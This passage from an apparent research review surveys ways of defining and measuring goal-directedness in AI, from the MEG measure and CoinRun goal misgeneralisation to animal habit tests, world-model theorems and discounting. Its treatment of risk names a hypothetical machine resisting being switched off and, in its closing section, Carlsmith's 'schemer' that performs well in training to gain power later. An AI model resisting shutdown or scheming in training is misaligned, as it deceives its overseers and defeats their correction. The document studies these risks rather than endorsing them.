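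Orseau and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by using uniform priors. They steered a triangle along various paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The researchers calculated a penalty for each class of hypotheses, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under that class. A lower penalty is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better class by about 2.7.

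| Path of the triangle | Device penalty | Agent penalty | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

These verdicts agree with intuition. But the explainability criterion is about how goal-directed the triangle is, and the posterior probability measures only how sure we should be that it is an agent. The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon and about 98,000 to 1 for the roundabout route to the blue one, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.

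The method can only choose between the explanations it has, even when neither fits. For the random path, the calculation gives the device class a probability of 92 per cent. But assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the four directions would have given a penalty of 138.6, lower than that of either class.

In a further experiment, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents could not change their goals, the agent penalty was 92.14 and the device penalty was 64.49, so the device explanation was better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent penalty for the same path fell to 30.30, making the agent explanation better. A device class with a better memory might have reversed the result again.

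### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone doesn't say how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that is possible in the situation. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

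π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(β · *U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(β · *U*(*s*, *b*)),

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s* and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β stands for how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With a negative β it favours bad actions.

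The score of a policy π for the utility function *U* is then

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) − ln(1/*n<sub>t</sub>*) ) ].

Here *t* runs over the decisions, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of actions available at decision *t*, and the average is over what the system actually does. The first logarithm is higher when the goal predicts an action better, and the second is the score a random guess would get. We choose the β that gives the best prediction. When there are several decisions, the formula for π<sub>β</sub> must also account for later ones, and an algorithm computes its values backwards from the last decision.

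Take one choice between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0.

- A system that always chooses the better action is perfectly predictable with a very large β. Its score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69.
- A system that chooses it three times in four fits best at β = ln 3. Its score is (3/4) ln(3/4) + (1/4) ln(1/4) + ln 2, or about 0.13.
- A system that chooses at random fits best at β = 0 and scores 0.

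So a system that chooses correctly three times in four scores less than a fifth of the maximum, because knowing its goal removes only a small part of our uncertainty about what it will do.

To score the corridor robots, we let them take two steps from cell 4 and define utility as the number of steps towards the charger.

| Robot | Charger always at the right end | Charger equally often at either end |
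|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Rule-follower | 1.39 | 0 |
| Stumbler | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Twitcher | 0 | 0 |

The rule-follower gets the same score as the planner until the charger moves. Agents and Devices at least uses a prior that favours the simpler rule. MEG has no such prior, because it compares the goal only with random guessing and never with a mechanical explanation. This makes MEG easier to calculate, but it leaves out half of the comparison that the explainability criterion requires.

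MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of the measure.

- Multiplying the utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Some older methods lack this property and would make a mouse look more interested in cheese if we doubled all the utilities.
- The score is never negative. Its maximum is the sum of ln *n<sub>t</sub>* over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best one or the only worst one.
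- A system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect.
- If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only by way of some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome, when we allow any utility function over each.

The second property is odd because a robot that always moves away from the charger gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and that anyone who dislikes the result can give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. The planner would score higher over ten steps than over two, even though the robot would be no more directed towards the charger, so scores can be meaningfully compared only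 within one task.

When we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The class must not include functions of the system's own actions, or else every policy without randomness can reach the maximum, including the twitcher, which would get it for the goal of twitching. MacDermott and colleagues recommend choosing variables that the actions influence, such as the state of the environment. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

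The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than its chosen move. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for every other square. One score was calculated for this reward and another for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

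In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took random actions at a rate that rose from 10 to 90 per cent. As MacDermott and colleagues expected, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost nothing, and its score with an unknown goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09. But the true-reward score was surprisingly low even at 10 per cent, given that an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The likely reason is that π<sub>β</sub> makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore act optimally nearly all the time and still get a low score because it doesn't avoid the worst mistakes.

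The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as squares were added. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although the last figure rises slightly. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. When the goal was treated as unknown, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better. With one goal square, the score for an unknown goal averaged 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. The best-fitting goal should never score lower than the true one, but the network may not find it, so the scores for unknown goals are only lower bounds.

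To measure MEG, we must also be able to run different policies in the environment, and the measurement may take too much computation in large environments. A low score can mean we measured the wrong variables. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different situations.

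### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something easier to calculate for large systems. They ask how a policy might have come about. One way to generate a policy is to draw it at random from all possible policies. Another is to draw a reward function at random and then take a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. Their measure of goal-directedness is the ratio

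*G*(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a random reward) / P(π | drawn at random).

If a robot can go left or right in each of six corridor cells, there are 64 policies that depend only on its cell. The probability of drawing "right in every cell" at random from these is 1/64. If a random reward led to this policy with probability 1/8, *G* would be 8.

A third method samples sparse rewards, which are zero or near zero in all but a few states. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, since a reward is easier to specify if it concerns only a few states. Sparse rewards should also favour policies that look further ahead. The ratio can compare any two of the three methods.

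Nobody can list all the reward functions for a large environment, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy the probability *p* of having come from a reward, Bayes' rule implies that *G* = *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 80 per cent gives a score of 4.

They tried this on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose an action that left it in the same state. High-scoring policies did this less often and kept more states within reach. Earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues had linked these features to optimal policies that seek power.

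Xu and Rivera then studied LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematical problems, computing the training error from every token of a text, from ten tokens, or from one. They treated using every token as analogous to dense rewards, and using only one or ten as analogous to sparse rewards. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activations. It still ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token and then every-token training, when applied to copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems.

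This is good evidence that the training method leaves a recognisable trace in the model, but weak evidence about goals, because the copies with sparse training were still learning to predict text and nobody had shown independently that they were more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed when the definitions differ.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

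Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They criticise measures based on behaviour, such as MEG, and measures based on a system's internal states. They place Xu and Rivera's measure in the second group.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases in which trying and not trying look the same. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and of a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think these problems are easy to repair. MEG already handles them reasonably well by giving a score of 0. They object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. But a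 measure of evidence should be 0 when behaviour cannot provide any evidence about the goal.

Their argument about the content of goals is stronger. Suppose a mouse runs to a piece of cheese. It may want this piece or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or own it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the behaviour we have seen will often fit both versions. We can also replace a term with a related one, such as "cheese" with "cream cheese", or "possession" with "legal ownership". In CliffWorld, for example, the agent's reward covered four squares, but a goal covering only the nearest ones predicted its behaviour better. More experiments can rule out some of the possible goals, but never all the alternatives.

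Inferring an agent's goal is harder still when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the other mouse has to consider what its rival expects of it, and so on. The causal diagrams behind MEG cannot contain such loops. Game theory can handle them, but it needs further assumptions about what each player knows and whether they cooperate, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. These problems limit current methods, but they don't show that the mice have no determinate goals.

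Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so what we learn from one system may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing in its brain would represent cheese as such.

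Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. The result is weak support for that conclusion, because separating two clouds of points is hardly a goal, and goals would be difficult to detect in raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's own limitations might explain the failure, although a second type of classifier failed too.

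Rajcic and Søgaard's main point is that researchers who justify a measure of goal-directedness by appeal to Dennett's intentional stance cannot claim that the measure detects a property the system has by itself. In the intentional stance, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well for its purpose. The measure shows how well a particular formal model fits the system. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures for this reason, but they want researchers to state the assumptions behind the models and to use the models only where those assumptions are reasonable.

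Dennett thought that a pattern could depend on the observer's interests and still be real. In his essay "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more compact than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data because they tolerate different amounts of error, and both may make useful predictions. There may be no further fact about which of them is right. But neither has invented the pattern they found, because their description could have failed if the data had been different.

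The same goes for the scores in the corridor. Once we have chosen the task and the utility function, the planner's 1.39 is as objective as any other calculation, and the twitcher scores 0 whoever observes it. But we still have to choose the variables, and no general rule converts a score for one set of variables into a score for another. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this when they say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides. Dennett's reply thus saves the claim that a system is goal-directed towards something in particular, but it doesn't give us a single number for how goal-directed the system is overall.

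Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put systems into realistic simulations and observe how persistently they act and how they respond to constraints, without first deciding what their goals are. They admit that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations did not cover. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* instead proposes interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Whether a mechanism does this would not depend on which description an observer finds most useful. But researchers using such a test would still have to determine what goal the mouse that looks for something yellow is pursuing.

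## Whether the goal survives a change of circumstances

When someone moves the charger from cell 7 to cell 1, the planner turns around and goes left. The rule-follower still goes to cell 7, then pushes against the end wall forever because its run ends only when it reaches the charger. The twitcher keeps twitching. The stumbler heads for the charger's new location, though it still takes one wrong step in four. Because cell 4 is the middle of the corridor, the stumbler needs the same number of steps on average as before.

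The generalisation criterion therefore ranks the planner and the stumbler above the other two robots. It comes from Shah's test of whether a goal predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses the idea to explain a common worry about AI, which is that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee might stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The machine may never have encountered anyone trying to switch it off, so the prediction holds only if its goal stays the same when its situation changes.

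### Goals and habits

Psychologists argued about this in the first half of the twentieth century. Many believed that a rat learning a maze was only strengthening links between stimuli and responses, but Edward Tolman thought it was forming a map. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats that were new to it, which supported his view.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) surveys the research that grew out of this dispute. In this tradition, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that past rewards have reinforced and that does not depend on what the outcome is worth now.

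Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test, called outcome devaluation.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters spoil the pellets for the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenters count how often it presses.

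After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they have come to dislike than for food they still like. After extensive training they keep pressing for the disliked food, which suggests that pressing has become a habit. The lever must deliver no food during the test, because otherwise the rats could learn from experience that pressing now brings food they dislike. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as other rats while the lever delivered nothing, and pressed less than the others only when the pellets came back.

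A second test, contingency degradation, makes the food equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat should then press less. Moving the charger is closer to this test, since it changes where the robot's steps lead. To devalue the charger, we would have to fill the robot's battery. The planner would go to the charger anyway, and whether that is evidence against its being goal-directed depends on whether its goal was to reach the charger or to have a full battery. Devaluation experiments also assume that the rat's goal is a meal it will enjoy.

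The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Participants with three days of training kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those with one day. For years this was the only such result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through long training.

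In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left or right of a screen meant that a shock to the wrist on that side was coming unless the student pressed the foot pedal on the same side in time. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. They gave no shocks at all during the test, but the students did not know this. A student acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. The groups with more practice did not show stronger habits in this experiment or in the other four, two of which repeated the snack study.

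*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later induced habits with a phone game, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite having trained more. Results in rats also vary, so repetition alone evidently doesn't make goal-directed behavior habitual. Rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon lost this sensitivity, while those in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

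The tests can also give wrong results. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the second test did not detect habits in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite mistake in *The evaluation of devaluation*. If experimenters do not devalue the outcome enough, a person may keep pressing because they still want the snack, and the experimenters may mistake this goal-directed action for a habit.

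### Planning and stored values

Dolan and Dayan connect the two kinds of control with two methods from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Model-based control uses a learned model of the environment to work out where different sequences of actions would lead, then picks the best. Model-free control skips this costly simulation. It stores an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total future reward from each situation *s* and corrects it after every step. If a step from *s* to *s′* brings reward *r*, the error in the estimate is

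δ = *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

A learner that expected 5, received 1 and now expects another 6 has an error of 2, so it raises its estimate for *s*.

The stored numbers contain no record of what the reward was or how the learner got it. A robot that learned this way with the charger always in cell 7 would have high values for the cells on the right. If the charger moved, the robot would have to go right and find nothing, probably many times, before those values changed. A model-based robot could correct its map and turn round at once.

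Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task that distinguishes model-free from model-based learning in people. The player starts with two options, each of which usually leads to a different situation but occasionally leads to the other option's usual one. The player then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the situation it rarely leads to, and the player wins. A model-free learner will repeat that first choice because a reward followed it. A model-based learner will switch because the other option leads to the winning situation more often. A mixture of the two methods fitted people's choices best, and the proportions varied widely between people.

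Behaviour that passes a devaluation test does not necessarily come from planning. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* reports that Dolan and Dayan's framework defines model-based choices as goal-directed. But in an exploratory analysis, the phone game study found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. In the corridor example, a model-free robot would turn round as promptly as the planner if it could see the charger and had trained with it at both ends.

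### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When a system does badly in a new environment, it may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and went to the right end, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

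The agent failed at getting coins, but it generalised well if its goal was to go right. We therefore have to say which goal we mean before we can apply the criterion. The intended goal is the wrong one to use if we want to know whether a system is goal-directed at all. Langosco and colleagues accordingly define goal misgeneralisation with the method from *Agents and Devices*. A policy meets their definition if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the device hypotheses. In a small grid, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got lost when it started from a new place.

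Some goal will always fit behaviour we have already seen, so we have to use the goal to predict what happens after a further change. The CoinRun agent might have wanted to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 runs where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the agent's behaviour did not match its own learned estimate of value.

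The same precaution applies to the rule-follower. Moving the charger doesn't refute the idea that this robot wants to be at the right end. But if we swap the wires to its motors, so that a command to step right moves it left, it will end up in cell 1 and stay there. A robot that wanted to be at the right end and could learn how its commands worked would reverse them.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze with cheese scattered over a region in one corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different solution,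 in which the agent kept learning on levels with relocated coins but received no information about rewards there. This is useful in practice, but those levels were no longer new to the agent.

More recent work has tried to choose better training levels and to predict which goal a system will learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to minimize their largest shortfall from the best possible reward. It also checks that low-scoring agents are still capable. In a game where agents need keys to open chests, for instance, low-scoring agents were good at collecting keys and collected more than they could use.

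Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with another object. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and fitted a score to each object so that

P(*A* rather than *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(*B*) − score(*A*))).

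An object that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted on some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7 per cent of the others. The training had not required this consistency, because the agents had learned to seek only one object at a time. The agents also had to act on these preferences by finding their way to the objects, rather than just answer questions about them.

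The agents often sought only part of what had earned them rewards. Many favoured objects of the right shape, whatever their colour. Shape doesn't always matter more than colour, though. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned to value the second object's other feature less, so reversing the order of training could change what they finally sought. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a simple model, even when the goal was unintended, but their mazes were small and the changes mild.

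### What general competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a system that copes with many different tasks must contain a model of how its environment works, even if it relies on a large stock of responses. Their theorem has three main assumptions.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
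- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal ψ up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance: P<sub>π</sub>(ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max<sub>π′</sub> P<sub>π′</sub>(ψ).

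The conclusion is that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. If *p* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate *p̂* satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor without a charger, where the floor of cell 4 is slippery and an attempt to step right from there succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. We give the robot a choice of two goals. It can step left first and then succeed at most *k* times in 100 attempts to step right from cell 4, or it can step right first and then succeed more than *k* times. Its first step shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. If it steps right for every *k* below 75 and left for every *k* from 75 upwards, *p* must be about 3/4.

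These goals have a depth of 201, with one sub-goal for the first step and two for each attempt. With δ = 0.1 and *p* = 3/4, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.046 of the true value. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.14.

Richens and colleagues prove that the guarantee disappears for an agent that pursues only goals it can reach in its next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the guarantee to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully see, and it requires competence at far fewer goals. Random choice makes the estimate less accurate and requires δ to be below 1/2.

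The theorem shows that even a purely behavioural definition can imply something about a system's internals. If the definition requires competence at enough long tasks, any system that meets it must contain a lot of information about its environment, however the system was built. But as Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't show that the system uses this information to plan. A large enough lookup table would also satisfy the assumptions, so behavioural and structural definitions can still differ on which systems have goals.

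The theorem also doesn't match the criterion, because it concerns an agent that pursues different goals in one environment, whereas the criterion is whether a system pursues one goal in different environments. An agent that does whatever it is told may have no goal of its own, and the theorem doesn't cover the planner, because the planner only ever seeks the charger.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt is closer to the criterion. It shows that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a lamp beside the charger is lit exactly when the charger has power. As long as nothing changes, a robot can plan well knowing only that the two go together. If someone replaces the lamp with one that is always lit, the robot also has to know that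 the lamp never powered the charger.

### Which changes should count?

No system adapts to every possible change, so a definition of goal-directedness that required this would exclude all of them. For example, if the wires to the planner's motors were swapped, it would move away from the charger unless it could learn that its commands now had the opposite effect.

One answer is to count only the changes that a system has noticed. De Wit and colleagues did something similar after the shock experiment by asking the students whether they had believed that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. A student who still expected a shock would have had a good reason to press the pedal. Dennett's intentional stance also allows for mistaken beliefs. But the rule-follower notices nothing, so no change could count against it. A definition therefore has to count noticing changes,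 as well as responding to them, towards goal-directedness.

It is better to decide in advance which changes to consider, leaving out those that make the goal impossible or that no sensor could have detected in time. One system then ranks above another if it copes with every change the other does, and at least one more. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, a robot that can find a relocated charger but can't relearn its motor commands is neither above nor below one with the opposite abilities. To rank them, we would have to decide how much each change matters.

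Requiring a minimum level of success after every change in the range may still be too strict. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, every agent failed completely at some goals. This violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the reconstructed model still shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. At least in this small environment, good average performance was nearly as informative as meeting the theorem's stricter condition would have been.

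Shah's word "new" raises another difficulty, because whether a situation is new depends on what the system has met before, and a policy contains no record of that. A planner that has never seen the charger in cell 1 can have the same policy as a robot that practised there a thousand times. A purely behavioural definition must treat them alike, so it can measure how many circumstances a system copes with but not whether any were new to it.

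## How far ahead a goal-directed system must look

From cell 4, the planner needs to look only three steps ahead to reach the charger. Unlike the earlier criteria, the far-sightedness criterion would rank it higher if its goals also covered what happens in the corridor next year, because it requires the timescale of a system's goals to grow with its goal-directedness.

The 2021 review found this intuition almost only in writing on AI alignment. Elsewhere, short-sighted systems also count as goal-directed. A rat can pass the devaluation test even if it doesn't care about the future, and Dennett's thermostat responds only to the current temperature.

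Alignment authors treat timescale in different ways. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists six abilities that make up goal-directed agency: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Scale is how far the effects that matter to a system extend in space and time. Ngo later gave the example of an AI rewarded for solving maths problems, which might learn the goal of solving them by any means possible or only by thinking about them. He called only the first goal large-scale, and conceded that the term might be a bad one. The two goals differ mainly in the means the system would consider, and only indirectly in time.

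Shah's list of designs that might not be goal-directed includes act-based agents, which are designed to satisfy only their supervisor's short-term preferences. Eric Drexler contrasts his bounded AI services with goal-directed systems partly because the services have only enough resources to consider short-term consequences.

These researchers worry about behaviour that makes sense only for a system that considers delayed outcomes, such as gathering resources as an instrumental subgoal. This worry is a good reason to ask how far ahead a system looks, but a weak reason to define "goal-directed" as requiring a long timescale. A chess program with no goals beyond the end of the game may still do everything it can to win.

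### Three kinds of looking ahead

A system can be "long-term" because it values distant outcomes, plans many steps ahead, or can complete long tasks. The review's test concerns the first of these, but people often confuse the three.

How many steps ahead a system plans can easily differ from how far away its goal is. Someone who plants an acorn to grow an oak has a one-step plan for an outcome a century away. A chess program may search twenty moves ahead, though its goal extends no further than checkmate. A system that only follows a rule could travel down a corridor a million cells long without planning at all. A model-free robot doesn't plan either, but it can find a distant charger by comparing the values it has stored for the neighbouring cells.

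METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures only the length of tasks a system can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in experts' time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The estimates come from over a hundred software tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its collection contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

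A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model worked for 16 hours or planned that far ahead. It might complete a long task by repeatedly doing the next obvious thing. The horizon also doesn't measure whether the model values anything that happens after the task is finished.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually expresses how much a system values later outcomes by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. A reward on the next step counts in full, a reward on the step after that is multiplied by γ, the next by γ², and so on. If the rewards are *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and so on, their total value is

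*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

With γ = 0 the system cares only about its next reward, and with γ = 1 it doesn't mind waiting.

Suppose the charger in cell 7 is worth 3 and someone leaves a battery worth 1 in cell 3, one step to the left of the robot. Taking either ends the run.

1. A step to the left brings 1 immediately, so going for the battery is worth 1.
2. The charger is three steps to the right. The first two steps bring nothing and the third brings 3, so going for the charger is worth 3γ².
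3. The robot does better to go for the charger if 3γ² > 1, which means γ > 1/√3, or about 0.58.

A robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 values the charger at 0.75 and takes the battery. With γ = 0.9, it values the charger at 2.43 and goes right, toward the charger. If the charger were thirty steps away, γ would have to exceed about 0.96 for the robot to choose it.

A robot with a fixed horizon of two steps ignores all later rewards, so it will take the battery no matter how much the charger is worth. The robot with γ = 0.5 still gives distant rewards some weight, and would go right for a charger worth more than 4.

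We can't infer a robot's discount factor from a single choice. A robot that takes the battery may be impatient, or it may be perfectly patient and value the charger at only 0.9. To tell which, we can start it in cell 5, where both rewards are two steps away. The impatient robot with γ = 0.5 now goes to the charger, while the patient one still goes to the battery.

The criterion ranks the robot with γ = 0.9 above the one with γ = 0.5. But each does what best serves its own preferences, and it is hard to see why patience should make one more goal-directed. Some foresight does seem necessary. If we remove the battery and set γ to 0, the robot has a reason to move towards the charger only when it is in cell 6. In every other cell, all moves are equally good to it, so its goal explains almost nothing it does. With any γ above 0, the robot heads for the charger from every cell. This supports requiring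 a minimum of foresight, a weaker condition than the review's.

### Goals that reach beyond training

Developers can choose how far ahead outcomes count in training, but the trained system may value outcomes further off than that. Carlsmith (2023) considers this possibility in *Scheming AIs* because what he calls a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode.

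Developers usually use "episode" to mean any natural unit of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith defines it more strictly, as the period after an action during which its consequences can affect how training changes the system. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it can't penalize the system for ignoring consequences more than six months away. A beyond-episode goal gives the system a reason to care what happens after this period, while a within-episode goal does not.

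The two definitions can give different answers. Carlsmith cites experiments by David Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day counted as a separate episode, so one would expect the agent to learn to take the point, and simple agents trained with a standard method did. But some agents trained by Q-learning, which tracks the average reward each action has brought, gave almost 90 per cent of the time. This is probably because an agent that often gives also receives the 10 points more often, so giving becomes associated with high reward. Training had encouraged these agents to look beyond what their designers called an episode.

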